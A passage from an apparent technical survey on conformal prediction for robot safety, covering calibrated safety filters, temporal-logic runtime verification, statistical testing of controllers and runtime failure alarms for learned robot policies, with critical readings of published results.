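In simulation, Mei and colleagues found that calibration reduced missed obstacles by 70%, and the robot had no collisions. On a real four-legged robot in unfamiliar indoor spaces, calibration reduced missed obstacles by 93.3% and improved safety by 40% over the baselines. The safety improvement grew to 46.7% when the robot moved more than three times as fast. They then replaced the boxes with a detailed map of occupied space, which follows the shapes of objects more closely. In difficult simulated rooms, the map raised the success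 rate by 46% without any collisions.

The guarantee has several conditions:

- New rooms must come from the same distribution as the calibration rooms, and obstacles must not move. A chair that someone shifts during the run is outside the guarantee.
- The proof covers a finite set of states. In practice, the planner uses a fixed set of sampled states, and the guarantee doesn't extend to camera images taken between them.
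- Calibration counts only visible obstacles, so the planner has to treat space it can't see as possibly occupied. It also has to account correctly for the robot's own motion.

The failure rate applies to rooms rather than individual moments, so in up to a fraction ε of rooms, the robot may misjudge an obstacle every time it passes.

### A trained filter among moving agents

In *Conformal Predictive Safety Filter for RL Controllers in Dynamic Environments*, Strawn, Ayanian and Lindemann (2023) apply a predictive filter to a controller trained by reinforcement learning, or trial and error. The filter is a neural network that receives the controller's planned path, forecasts of the other agents' positions for the next seven steps, and the calibrated radii around those positions. It outputs a path that stays close to the planned one but outside the discs defined by the radii.

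The permitted failure rate was 1%. In 1,000 simulated runs with four other agents, the results were:

| Controller | Collisions | Timeouts | Average time to goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GA3C, learned | 49 | 14 | 7.5 s |
| GA3C with filter | 10 | 8 | 8.3 s |
| ORCA, rule-based | 3 | 27 | 8.7 s |
| ORCA with filter | 2 | 15 | 8.4 s |

The filter cut GA3C's collisions by 80%, to 10 in 1,000, which is exactly the permitted rate. For ORCA, which was already cautious, the filter mainly reduced timeouts. Replacing the conformal radii with radii from a Gaussian model increased GA3C's time to goal to about 10 seconds.

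The match with the permitted rate is not a confirmation of the guarantee, though. Dividing 1% among 80 time steps with 1,000 calibration runs gives

k = ⌈1,001 × (1 − 0.01/80)⌉ = 1,001,

and there is no 1,001st score, so every radius should have been infinite. Finite radii would take at least 7,999 runs. The filter worked with finite radii, so these can't be the ones that the theorem requires. Training also turned the requirement to stay outside the discs into a penalty, and a trained network can violate a penalty. Strawn and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee holds only under idealised assumptions. These include other agents that don't react to the robot, although the simulated ones did.

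### Learned sets of safe states

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability is another way to build a filter. It computes a value V for each state, which is positive if some policy can keep the robot safe from there and negative if failure is inevitable. The calculation also produces that safe policy. The filter lets the controller act while V stays positive and otherwise switches to the safe policy. Exact calculation becomes impractical as the number of state variables grows, so researchers train neural networks to approximate V. These networks may label unsafe states as safe.

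*Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (Lin and Bansal, 2024) uses conformal prediction to check such networks. A simple version of the check draws states at random and simulates the learned safe policy from each one. If the run fails, its score is the network's value V for the starting state. If the run succeeds, it gets the lowest possible score. With 1,000 states and ε = 0.01, the threshold q̂ is the 991st smallest score (the tenth highest). If the filter treats only states with V > q̂ as safe, it will wrongly accept at most 1% of randomly drawn states, averaged over calibration sets.

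Each score covers a whole simulated run, so the check avoids the problem of many separate readings on one path. But an aggressive controller pushes a robot with a filter towards the edge of the safe set, where the network's mistakes are likely to be, so the robot doesn't visit states at random. If the 1% of states that are wrongly accepted all lie in a narrow band containing 5% of all states, one in five states in that band is unsafe.

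*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* instead adjusts the switching threshold during use. After each step, the filter compares the network's safety estimate for the action with an updated estimate based on the next camera image. It records how much too high the first estimate was and uses the adaptive rule to set the next threshold from these past errors. In the long run, the controller keeps control and V then falls below the required margin on at most a fraction ε of all steps.

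The guarantee applies to the network's value, not the robot's actual safety. If the network wrongly assigns high values to dangerous states both before and after a step, the filter records no error. The guarantee also doesn't cover what happens after the switch to the learned safe policy.

The researchers tested the method on a simulated car that steers around two obstacles and on CarGoal, a harder navigation task with fixed and movable obstacles. In some of the car tests, they varied the speed or steering randomly at every step, which had not happened in training. With ε = 0.2, the average number of steps per run at which V was below the margin was:

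| Test | Steps per run | No filter | Fixed threshold | Adaptive threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, as in training | About 600 | 15.0 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| Car, random speed | About 600 | 15.2 | 3.8 | 2.0 |
| Car, random steering | About 600 | 19.9 | 4.8 | 1.7 |
| Car, both | About 600 | 17.8 | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| CarGoal | 1,000 | 287.2 | 140.1 | 36.0 |

The adaptive threshold did better in every test, and its violation rates were far below the permitted 20%. But the counts rely on the same learned V, so they don't show how often the car hit anything. On CarGoal, both filters also cut the number of goals the car reached per run from 5.9 to about 1.2. Lowering ε to 0.1 reduced the unsafe steps to 19.9 and the goals to 0.8.

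The paper also discusses an alternative, UNISafe, which uses conformal prediction before deployment to mark unfamiliar states and then treats them as failures. This way the robot avoids hazards it has never seen, but it may also refuse to enter unfamiliar places that are safe.

### Counting how bad a violation is

Standard adaptive calibration reacts in the same way whether a robot comes a centimetre too close to a wall or drives into it. Wu, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments*, make the reaction depend on the damage. Their controller learns to predict the next value of h and allows only actions for which the prediction is at least as large as the calibrated error. They add a factor for the damage to the usual adaptive rule:

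ε_{t+1} = ε_t + γ(ε − e_t × (1 + βc_t)),

where e_t is again 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise. The cost c_t is 0 if the robot is still in the allowed region and at most 1 if it is not, and β sets how much the cost matters.

With ε = 0.1, γ = 0.05 and β = 5, a step without a miss raises ε_t by 0.005. A harmless miss lowers it by 0.045, and a miss with the worst possible violation lowers it by 0.295, so the margin grows much faster after serious failures. In the long run, violations occur in at most a fraction ε of steps, and their average severity per step is at most ε/β, or 0.02 here.

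Both limits assume that the robot always has an action that satisfies the constraint. This is a strong assumption, because after several misses the margin can grow to the largest possible error. Wu and colleagues suggest a recovery manoeuvre such as emergency braking, but braking next to a wall doesn't move the robot away from it, so the constraint could still fail.

They ran the method on four simulated systems for 10,000 steps each, with tasks that rewarded the controller for leaving the allowed region. It had fewer and less costly violations than standard adaptive calibration on all four. These are the results for MountainCar, in which a weak car has to rock itself out of a valley. Lower values of the task objective are better:

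| Method | ε | Steps with a violation | Average cost per step | Task objective (scaled) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.1 | 5.98% | 0.00376 | −2.06 |
| Cost-aware | 0.1 | 1.53% | 0.00079 | −1.91 |
| Standard | 0.01 | 0.89% | 0.00023 | −1.94 |
| Cost-aware | 0.01 | 0.30% | 0.00007 | −1.88 |

At the same ε, the cost-aware rule clearly reduced violations. But the standard rule with ε = 0.01 did better than the cost-aware rule with ε = 0.1 on all three measures, so a team could have obtained much of the benefit by choosing a stricter target. At ε = 0.1, the average cost per violation fell only from about 0.063 with the standard rule to 0.052 with the cost-aware rule, so most of the reduction in cost came from having fewer violations.

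The clearest sign of faster recovery comes from a simulated oscillator whose dynamics changed during the run. Both controllers left the allowed region after the change. In the excerpt Wu and colleagues show, the cost-aware controller returned after one violation, while the standard one had ten.

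## Checking temporal-logic requirements from sampled runs

A safety filter keeps a robot away from one kind of danger, such as a wall. A delivery robot should also reach the door on time and keep its distance from people on the way, and whether it does depends on the whole run.

Engineers write such requirements in signal temporal logic (STL), which combines conditions on measured quantities with "and", "or", "not" and operators for time. The main time operators are F ("eventually") and G ("always"), each with a time window. Suppose the robot has four seconds to come within 0.5 m of a door and must always stay at least 1 m from a person. In STL, this is

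F[0,4] (distance to door ≤ 0.5) and G[0,4] (distance to person ≥ 1).

A run also has a robustness value ρ, which is positive if the run meets the requirement and negative if it doesn't, and whose size is the margin. To compute it, each condition becomes a number that is positive when the condition holds. "Eventually" takes the largest of these numbers in its time window, "always" takes the smallest, and "and" takes the smaller of its two parts. One run might look like this:

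| Time | 0 s | 1 s | 2 s | 3 s | 4 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to door | 4.0 m | 2.9 m | 1.8 m | 0.9 m | 0.2 m |
| 0.5 − distance to door | −3.5 | −2.4 | −1.3 | −0.4 | 0.3 |
| Distance to person | 3.0 m | 2.1 m | 1.4 m | 1.6 m | 2.5 m |
| Distance to person − 1 | 2.0 | 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.5 |

The largest door value is 0.3 and the smallest person value is 0.4, so ρ is 0.3 m. The robot would still meet the requirement if every distance changed by less than 0.3 m. If it were a second slower, it would be 0.9 m from the door at the deadline, and ρ would be −0.4 m.

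This value measures margins in space. *Learning-Based Approaches to Predictive Monitoring with Conformal Statistical Guarantees* (Cairoli, Bortolussi and Paoletti, 2023) also describes a version that measures how far events could shift in time. Like the MPC constraints for pedestrians, neither version accounts for what happens between two measurements.

### Testing a controller before use

A team can check a finished controller by running it many times and computing ρ for each run. Each run includes the sensors, the controller and the robot's motion, so the team doesn't need a mathematical model of the camera or the neural network. The nonconformity score of a run is −ρ, and the usual threshold q̂ gives a lower bound for the next run:

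ρ ≥ −q̂ with probability at least 1 − ε.

Suppose the team makes 99 runs, and the five lowest values of ρ are −0.10, 0.02, 0.05, 0.11 and 0.14 m. For ε = 0.05, the threshold is the 95th smallest score, which corresponds to the fifth-lowest ρ. This gives a positive lower bound of 0.14 m, even though one run failed. The next run will have a margin of at least 0.14 m with probability at least 95%, averaged over the possible sets of 99 runs.

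In their survey, Lindemann and colleagues apply this to a neural network that balances a pole on a moving cart. The pole had to stay within 0.2 radians of upright, and the cart within 4.5 units of its starting area, for 228 steps. With 100, 300 and 500 calibration runs and a 95% target, coverage was 0.950, 0.956 and 0.952 over 500 repetitions. The average lower bound on ρ was 0.113 each time. If ρ is at least 0.113, the pole stays within 0.2 − 0.113 = 0.087 radians of upright, but the cart is only guaranteed to stay within 4.387 units of its starting area. Because ρ is the smaller of two margins in different units, it gives almost no information about the cart here.

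An unreliable controller can still get a positive marginal bound. With 19 runs and ε = 0.05, the bound is the lowest ρ, so it is positive whenever all 19 runs succeed. A controller that fails in 10% of runs will pass this test 13.5% of the time, and the team will then think it is at least 95% reliable. The marginal guarantee allows this because it is an average over all possible sets of 19 runs, including those that give a negative bound.

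### What samples and proofs establish

The calibration-conditional bound closes this gap. For the same 99 runs and δ = 0.05, the bound is the second-lowest ρ, 0.02 m. At least 95% of future runs will have at least this margin, unless the calibration runs were among the unlucky 5% of possible sets of 99 runs.

A binomial confidence bound, also called a Clopper–Pearson bound, counts failures and ignores the margins. It gives the highest failure rate at which the team would still have at least a 5% chance of seeing so few failures. For one failure in 99 runs, this is 4.7%. The two methods always agree on whether the controller passes, because both rest on the same binomial calculation. If a second run had failed, the second-lowest ρ would be negative and the binomial bound would rise to about 6.2%, so the controller would miss the 5% target under both methods. The conformal bound also gives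 the size of the margin.

| Method | Result for the 99 runs | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal conformal bound | ρ ≥ 0.14 m | Holds for the next run with 95% probability, averaged over sets of runs |
| Calibration-conditional bound | ρ ≥ 0.02 m | Holds for at least 95% of future runs, except with 5% probability over the set of runs |
| Binomial bound | Failure rate ≤ 4.7% | Limits the share of failing runs, with the same exception, but not how badly they fail |
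| Exhaustive proof | Impossible, since one run failed | Would cover every run that the model allows |

Testing temporal-logic requirements on sampled runs is called statistical model checking, and it often uses sequential tests, which can stop early. Suppose a team wants to distinguish a failure rate of 0.1% from one of 1%, with a 5% chance of error either way. A fixed-size test needs 628 runs and allows two failures. A sequential test can accept the controller after 326 runs without a failure, or reject it as soon as two of the first 100 runs fail.

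An exhaustive proof covers every starting state and disturbance that the model allows, however unlikely, so it involves no sampling and no failure probability. But Cairoli and colleagues explain that no tool can always give a correct yes or no for systems that combine continuous motion with switches between modes. Reachability tools compute a set larger than the states the robot can reach, and if this set overlaps the unsafe states, the result is "unknown". Falsification tools search for a failing run, but not finding one doesn't prove that the requirement holds. A proof also doesn't cover events outside the model, and cameras in particular usually have no adequate model.

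### Checking a run before it ends

A controller that succeeds in 99% of runs can still fail in the current one. *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* (Lindemann, Qin and colleagues, 2023) describes how to check a run while it is under way. A neural network forecasts the rest of the run from the part already observed, and the software computes the robustness ρ of the two parts combined. Forecasts can be wrong, so the paper offers two ways to correct ρ.

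The direct method calibrates the error in ρ itself. The score of a calibration run is

s = ρ(forecast run) − ρ(actual run),

and the lower bound for the new run is ρ(forecast run) − q̂.

The indirect method first calibrates a radius r for the forecast state at each future step, with a permitted failure rate of ε/H for each of the H steps. It then replaces every condition h in the requirement by its worst value within that radius, which is at least

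h(forecast state) − L × r,

where L is the Lipschitz constant of h. "Always", "eventually" and "and" combine these worst values as before.

Suppose the delivery robot has reached the two-second mark, and the last two columns of the table are its forecast. If q̂ is 0.2 m, the direct bound is 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 m, and the run passes. Now suppose the indirect method allows for errors of 0.25 m in each distance at three seconds and 0.35 m at four. The worst value for the door is 0.3 − 0.35 = −0.05 m, and for the person it is 0.6 − 0.25 = 0.35 m. The run doesn't pass, but unlike the direct method's single number, these separate values show that the deadline is the problem and that the robot can speed up without coming too close to the person.

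The direct bound is usually tighter because it needs one threshold at ε instead of H thresholds at ε/H. The indirect method is also looser because it assumes that all errors lower ρ at once, while in a real run many of them cancel out or occur at steps that don't affect ρ. If all future states stay within their radii, ρ can fall below its forecast by at most L times the largest radius, so the direct correction can't exceed that amount, apart from sampling error.

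But the direct method subtracts the same q̂ from every run. Suppose the critical moment is the next step, where the forecast margin is 0.15 m and the radius is only 0.05 m. If the margins are much larger in the rest of the run, the indirect bound is 0.10 m and the direct bound is −0.05 m.

### A simulated jet and a simulated car

The first test used an F-16 simulator. The jet had to stay above 750 m for the next 200 steps, or two seconds, and the target coverage was 95%. With 5,680 calibration runs, the direct method's threshold was the 284th-largest error. The indirect method set the radius for each step to the largest error recorded at that step. With fewer than 3,999 calibration runs, every radius would have been infinite. The direct bound held in 96 of 100 test runs, and the indirect bounds were visibly lower. With either method, no run that passed the check went on to violate the requirement.

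In the second test, two learned controllers steered a car through a long left turn in the CARLA simulator. One requirement was that the car stay within 2.25 m of the lane's centre after the first ten seconds. The other was that whenever it strayed more than 1.25 m, a five-second stretch back within that distance had to begin within five seconds. There were only 200 calibration runs, too few for the indirect method. For the direct method, the results over 100 test runs were:

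| Controller | Requirement | Bound held | Passed the check but failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation learning | Stay near the centre | 95 | 1 |
| Imitation learning | Return to the centre | 98 | 1 |
| Learned barrier function | Stay near the centre | 95 | 0 |
| Learned barrier function | Return to the centre | 92 | 2 |

The 92 is within chance variation of the 95% target. The last column is harder to interpret because the study doesn't report how many runs passed the check. As with a robot that acts without asking, all the errors could be among the runs that pass. If only 20% of runs pass, a quarter of those could still violate the requirement. If a controller fails in only 2% of runs, a check with ε = 0.05 can miss every failure and still meet its target. Alarms for learned manipulation policies, the subject of the next section, have the same problem.

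The survey by Lindemann and colleagues repeats the F-16 test with a new requirement. The jet must stay above 100 ft, and it must fly no faster than 650 ft/s whenever it is below 300 ft. This time the indirect method uses a worst-step score instead of the union bound. Its coverage is still far above 95%, so the worst-case assumption accounts for much of the excess coverage.

Cairoli and colleagues instead train a network to imitate a slow but accurate checker. The network predicts from the robot's current state whether the requirement will hold, and they use conformal prediction to flag unreliable predictions. This is fast, but each new requirement means training a new network, whereas with a trajectory forecaster the team only has to recompute ρ and the threshold.

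### A small change in starting conditions

The survey also tests these checks under a distribution shift. The average starting altitude fell from 1,000 to 998 ft and the average speed rose from 650 to 651 ft/s, each a change of a fifth of a standard deviation. Coverage for the ordinary direct check fell below the 80% target, while the indirect check still met it because it is more conservative.

A robust version of the direct check also met the target. It allows a share r of the probability to move anywhere, as in the first repair by Rahaman and colleagues, and the estimated r was 0.129. With 700 calibration runs, this moves the threshold from the 561st to the 652nd smallest score. A 95% target would have been impossible because r exceeds 0.05. A two-foot shift in altitude is enough to make r this large, because r measures how many runs might differ, regardless of how much the difference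 matters.

### Planning to meet the requirement

The same worst-case calculation can guide a robot's plan. In *Signal Temporal Logic Control Synthesis among Uncontrollable Dynamic Agents with Conformal Prediction*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) consider requirements that involve both the robot and agents it doesn't control. They calibrate regions for the agents' future positions, then search for robot inputs that satisfy the requirement wherever the agents are within those regions. The search is a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables can only be 0 or 1. These variables record which conditions hold at which times.

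The regions come from a weighted worst-step score like that of Cleaveland and colleagues, extended to several agents. Yu and colleagues divide each error by the largest error seen in training for that agent and step, rather than optimising the weights.

Replanning is harder under a temporal-logic requirement than under a simple distance rule because the robot must account for its past, such as whether it visited a room by a certain time. New forecasts may also rule out the rest of the old plan. Yu and colleagues therefore jointly calibrate the forecasts made at every step and check each condition against the least restrictive forecast region so far. If the first planning problem has a solution, then with probability at least 1 − ε every later one does too, and the robot meets the requirement. The MPC theorem for pedestrians assumed that solutions would exist. Both theorems assume that the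 other agents don't react to the robot.

They tested two tasks with an 85% target. In the first, a heater had to keep a hall within 5 °C of two meeting rooms, whose occupants set their own temperatures, for an hour. In the second, a robot had to follow a leader past obstacles and end up in a given area. Each row covers 1,000 simulated runs:

| Task | Planner's aim | Replans | Had a plan at the start | Met the requirement | Average ρ | Total computing time |
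|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heating | Lowest cost | No | 1,000 | 955 | 0.15 | 0.15 s |
| Heating | Lowest cost | Yes | 999 | 986 | 0.07 | 5.9 s |
| Heating | Largest margin | No | 927 | 927 | 2.92 | 1.8 s |
| Heating | Largest margin | Yes | 923 | 890 | 2.80 | 147 s |
| Robot | Lowest cost | No | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.065 | 0.7 s |
| Robot | Lowest cost | Yes | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.065 | 14.8 s |

All six exceeded the target, even counting runs without a plan as failures. Replanning helped the cheapest heating plan but not the one with the largest margin, and Yu and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement to the difficulty of the optimisation. For the robot, replanning took about 0.74 seconds of each one-second step, which leaves little time to handle a longer task or more agents.

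### Requirements learned from examples

All these methods start from a formula that a person has written or a language model has translated from an instruction. In *Conformal Prediction for Signal Temporal Logic Inference*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) instead learn the formula from recordings that people have labelled as good or bad. Each recording has a label but no true robustness value, so the score has three levels. It is lowest if ρ is clearly on the correct side of zero for the label, higher if ρ is close to zero, and highest if ρ is clearly on the wrong side.

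The prediction set for a new recording is guaranteed to contain its label with probability 1 − ε. With only three levels, the sets can abruptly become useless. If ε is 0.05 and the formula is clearly wrong on more than about 5% of the calibration recordings, the threshold is the highest level and every set contains both labels. Li and colleagues include a smooth version of the calibration in training to make this less likely. The guarantee doesn't establish that the formula expresses what the labellers cared about.

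### Rare failures and changed controllers

Suppose a delivery robot fails catastrophically once in a million runs, and a team tests it 1,000 times. The team will almost certainly see no failure, but it would also see none 37% of the time if the robot failed once in a thousand runs. With 95% confidence, 1,000 failure-free runs show only that the failure rate is below 0.3%. Showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million failure-free runs, or 5.7 years of continuous testing at a minute per run.

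The robustness values don't rule out a rare catastrophe. Even if the lowest ρ in 1,000 runs is 0.2 m, a catastrophe can have a separate cause, such as a frozen camera, that doesn't show up in the ordinary runs. Extrapolating from the observed margins would require assuming a shape for their distribution, which conformal prediction is meant to avoid.

For rare events, the survey suggests importance sampling, which tests dangerous conditions more often than they occur and corrects for this afterwards. Suppose the robot can fail only when someone steps out in front of it on a wet floor, a condition that arises in one run in 10,000. If the robot completes 299 runs under that condition without failing, the team can be 95% confident that it fails in less than 1% of such runs, and therefore in less than one in a million overall. Ordinary sampling would need about three million runs to show this.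 However, the team has to know how often the condition occurs and that no other condition causes the failure. If nobody thought of a frozen camera, the test would leave it out, and so would the model in an exhaustive proof.

The guarantee from these runs also applies only to the controller that produced them. A new controller, like a new safety filter, changes which states the robot visits, so both the test before use and the check during a run need new data. If only the requirement changes, the team can reuse the old runs by computing the new ρ for each one, as long as the recordings contain the relevant quantities and the team didn't choose the requirement by looking at those runs.

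Repeated testing can mislead a team even if it tests each version on new runs. Suppose the team tries 20 versions of a controller, each of which fails in 3% of runs, and accepts the first that completes 100 runs without a failure. Each version has a 4.8% chance of passing, but the chance that at least one passes is 62%. If one does, the team would report a failure rate below 3% with 95% confidence. The team can avoid this by testing the chosen version on another set of runs, or by dividing δ among all the versions it plans to try.

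## Detecting failures of learned robot policies at runtime

A temporal-logic monitor needs a formula over measured quantities, such as the distance to a door. Such a formula is hard to write for folding a towel or wiping up a spill. Robots usually learn these tasks from demonstrations, with either a separate policy for each task or a VLA that follows many instructions. *SAFE* (Gu, Ju et al., 2025) reports that recent VLAs have success rates of 80% to 90% on familiar tasks and 30% to 60% on new ones.

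Unlike KnowNo's planner, a learned policy doesn't ask for help before it acts, so engineers add an alarm that runs while the robot moves. At each moment, the alarm computes a failure score from the camera images, the policy's internal activity or its planned motions. It goes off when the score is too high for that point in the task.

### A threshold that changes during the run

Even when everything goes well, scores are usually higher when the gripper closes on an object than when it moves through empty space, so a constant threshold is too strict for the grasp or too lenient for the rest. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) presents FAIL-Detect, a system that uses a threshold that changes over time, called a conformal band. Most later systems do the same.

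To build the band, they split a set of successful runs in two. The first part gives the average score μₜ at each time t and a scale σₜ, which is the largest deviation from that average once the most extreme runs are left out. Each run in the second part then gets one nonconformity score, that of its worst moment:

D = max over t of (sₜ − μₜ)/σₜ,

where sₜ is the failure score. (Their appendix prints the subtraction the other way round, which would calibrate a lower limit instead of an upper one.) The threshold q̂ comes from these values of D as usual, and the alarm goes off when sₜ exceeds μₜ + q̂σₜ.

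Suppose q̂ is 2. If the average score in free motion is 0.2 and the scale is 0.05, the limit there is 0.3. If the average during the grasp is 0.5 and the scale is 0.2, the limit is 0.9. A score of 0.6 would then set off the alarm in free motion but not during the grasp.

Because D covers the whole run, a new successful run stays under the band from start to finish with probability at least 1 − ε, where ε is the permitted rate of false alarms. This holds if the new run is exchangeable with the successful runs in the second part.

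### False alarms and missed failures

A band calibrated on successful runs guarantees that

P(alarm | the run succeeds) ≤ ε.

The guarantee does not cover failed runs. If the score were a random number unrelated to the robot, the alarm would still go off in about 5% of successful runs at ε = 0.05, as intended, but it would also go off in only about 5% of failed runs and miss the other 95%.

To limit misses, a team has to calibrate on failures. It records the peak value of D in each of N failed runs and takes the k-th smallest as the threshold, with k = ⌊(N + 1)ε⌋. For 19 failures and ε = 0.05, this is the lowest of the 19 peaks. A new failure of the same kind is equally likely to hold any of the 20 ranks, so its peak falls below all the others with probability 1/20, and

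P(no alarm | the run fails) ≤ ε.

*Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo et al., 2021) uses this principle to calibrate warning systems for drivers and for robot grasping. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) takes its examples of failure from people who watch recorded runs and flag unsafe behaviour. It then identifies a region of states that contains a chosen share of future errors, and the robot gives a warning on entering it.

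This second guarantee doesn't limit false alarms. If one of the 19 failures looked normal throughout, its peak is low, and most successful runs will exceed it and trigger the alarm. The team also has to collect failures, which can damage the robot or its surroundings, and the guarantee doesn't extend to new kinds of failure. Xu and colleagues saw a single policy for putting a square nut on a peg fail in at least six ways. The nut slipped out of the gripper early or late, ended up tilted in one of three ways, or never left the table.

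A team with both successful and failed runs can compute a threshold from each. If the threshold from successes is lower than the one from failures, any value in between satisfies both guarantees. If it is higher, the team has to give up one guarantee or find a better score.

Neither guarantee tells a user how likely an alarm is to be real, because that also depends on how often the robot fails. Suppose an alarm catches 80% of failures and goes off in 5% of good runs. In 1,000 runs, the results would be:

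| Share of runs that fail | Failures caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 16 | 49 | 25% |
| 10% | 80 | 45 | 64% |
| 50% | 400 | 25 | 94% |

Many of the benchmarks below use policies that fail in a third to a half of runs. If the same alarm were used on a robot that rarely fails, a much larger share of its warnings would be false.

### FAIL-Detect: an alarm without failure data

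FAIL-Detect learns its score from successful demonstrations alone. The score that worked best, logpZO, uses a neural network trained to turn familiar observations (image features and the robot's own state) into random noise with a standard normal distribution. The score is the squared length of the network's output, which tends to be large for unfamiliar observations because their outputs don't fit that distribution.

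Xu and colleagues tested this and eight other scores on four simulated tasks and two real ones, in which a two-armed robot folded a towel or cleaned up a spill. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of good runs without an alarm. An alarm that always goes off gets 50%. With the best score chosen for each setting, balanced accuracy averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robot. If the alarm went off in exactly 5% of good runs, the target rate, 76% would mean that it caught 57% of failures. These averages are somewhat optimistic, because a team has to choose its score before it knows which will do best.

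With most of the learned scores, the alarm came before a successful run would typically have finished. In the examples Xu and colleagues show, it coincided with a visible mistake, such as the nut slipping from the gripper or both arms dropping a hammer. The alarm therefore detected failures promptly but did not clearly predict them.

Letting the threshold vary also led to faster alarms. An earlier method, STAC, samples 256 possible motions at each step and checks whether they agree with those from the step before. On the nut task, where successful runs last about 151 steps, STAC took an average of 352 steps to raise an alarm with its original constant threshold and 119 with the conformal band. STAC needed 1.45 seconds of computing per step, compared with 0.04 for logpZO.

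The real-robot results have little statistical backing. A 5% false-alarm guarantee needs at least 19 runs in the second part of the calibration set. In five of the eight real-robot calibrations, that part had only 12 to 18 runs, so by the usual rule the band should have been infinitely wide.

### SAFE: one alarm for many tasks

FAIL-Detect treats anything unfamiliar as a sign of failure, which is a poor assumption for a VLA meant to handle new tasks. Gu and colleagues instead train a small network on successful and failed runs from several tasks. Its input is the activity in the VLA's last layer just before the model produces a motion. In some of the models, this activity moves into the same region when the robot fails, whatever the task.

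They tested SAFE on OpenVLA, an open-source VLA, and on π0 and π0-FAST, two models from the company Physical Intelligence. The measure is the chance that a failed run gets a higher score than a successful one, where 50% is guessing. The results for the simpler of SAFE's two networks were:

| Policy and benchmark | SAFE, seen tasks | SAFE, unseen tasks | Best other method, unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
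| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 (simulated) | 72.7% | 73.5% | 69.5% |
| π0-FAST, LIBERO-10 (simulated) | 90.1% | 80.4% | 85.3% |
| π0, LIBERO-10 (simulated) | 73.5% | 73.3% | 75.2% |
| π0, SimplerEnv (simulated) | 89.5% | 84.8% | 74.7% |
| π0-FAST, real arm | 86.8% | 64.2% | 60.3% |

SAFE averaged 78% on unseen simulated tasks, and no other method exceeded 74%. But on the real arm, ranking was much weaker for unseen tasks than for seen ones. That test used 13 tasks, three of them held out, with 30 successes and 30 failures per task.

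In LIBERO-10, a successful run ends as soon as the task is done, while a failed run continues until the time limit. A score that only measured elapsed time would separate the two perfectly, so it could be mistaken for a failure detector in studies that don't correct for run length. To avoid this, Gu and colleagues compared scores at the length of the shortest run for each task.

To provide a reference for how early the alarm came, people watched the failed runs and marked when they would have stepped in. At ε = 0.15, SAFE often raised its alarm before that point. For π0-FAST on LIBERO-10, it flagged 40% of the failures after the first time step, when the robot had barely moved. The score can then reflect little more than the task and the starting scene, so these alarms are closer to predicting that the task is too hard than to detecting a mistake. Some of the human marks are also late by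 design, because people were told to wait a few seconds or a few attempts before marking a failure if the robot froze or kept missing its grasp.

### What unseen tasks do to the false-alarm rate

SAFE calibrates its band on successful runs from the seen tasks. A successful run on a new task may have higher scores throughout, for example because the objects are unfamiliar, so it isn't exchangeable with the calibration runs and the limit on false alarms is no longer guaranteed. In the experiments, the false-alarm rate on unseen tasks stayed close to the target on two of the five benchmarks and exceeded it on the other three. None of the other methods kept to the target on all five either.

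Part of the excess may arise simply because Gu and colleagues chose SAFE's settings by its performance on the same held-out runs they then used for calibration. The engineer in the first section loses the guarantee in the same way by picking a model on the calibration cases.

A changed scene can degrade failure detection even more than a new task. Xu and colleagues crumpled the towel at the start and put a blue spatula beside it, or replaced the white cleaning towel with a green one. Most methods did worse with a band calibrated on the original scenes, and at times nearly every successful run set off the alarm. The researchers note that these successes were often slow or jerky and suggest that they should perhaps count as failures. They also tried bands calibrated on successful runs from the changed scene. This restores the assumption that calibration and test runs come from the same conditions,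 but it requires new data for every change. Raising the camera by 10 cm in simulation caused no such problem.

### FIPER: an alarm that needs two signals

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) introduces a system called FIPER. To reduce false alarms, FIPER warns of failure only when recent observations are unfamiliar and the policy is also uncertain about what to do next. It measures this uncertainty by sampling many possible motions and computing their entropy, which is low if they form a few tight groups. Variance would be a misleading measure. If a robot could pick up either of two blocks, its sampled motions would have high variance even if the motions for each block were nearly identical.

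Each score is a sum over a short window of recent values and has its own threshold. The alarm goes off only when both scores exceed their thresholds, so it can't go off more often than either score would alone, and the limit of ε for one score also holds for the combination. If either score could set off the alarm by itself, the union bound would give a limit of only 2ε.

FIPER's headline results are a balanced accuracy of 78% and an average detection time of 0.30, where 1 is the maximum length of a run. These come from three simulated and two real tasks, and the figures are averages over false-alarm targets from 1% to 10%. They depend on a threshold that the proof doesn't cover, which keeps the right share of successful runs below it at each moment but not over a whole run. Römer and colleagues also report the alternatives:

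| Alarm requires | Threshold | Covered by the proof | Failures caught | Good runs with an alarm | Detection time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both scores | Separate for each moment | No | 91% | 35% | 0.30 |
| Both scores | Conformal band | Yes | 72% | 16% | 0.47 |
| Both scores | Constant | Yes | 59% | 13% | 0.45 |
| Either score | Constant | No | 93% | 57% | 0.20 |

The band raises far fewer false alarms, but it catches fewer failures and catches them later. If 10% of runs fail, about 33% of its alarms would be real, compared with 22% for the headline version.

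Even the 16% is well above the targets, which average 5.5%. The test included altered scenes, where the guarantee doesn't apply. Römer and colleagues also trained and calibrated the observation score on the same runs, which they acknowledge the proof doesn't allow. For the real tasks they had only ten successful runs. Even a 10% target needs at least nine runs in the second part of the split, so dividing the ten evenly would leave too few for any of the targets.

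### Finding the moment when failure begins

SAFE's training labels apply to whole runs. If a robot carries a cup correctly for ten seconds and then drops it, the labels mark all ten seconds as failure. Two systems from 2026 are designed to correct this.

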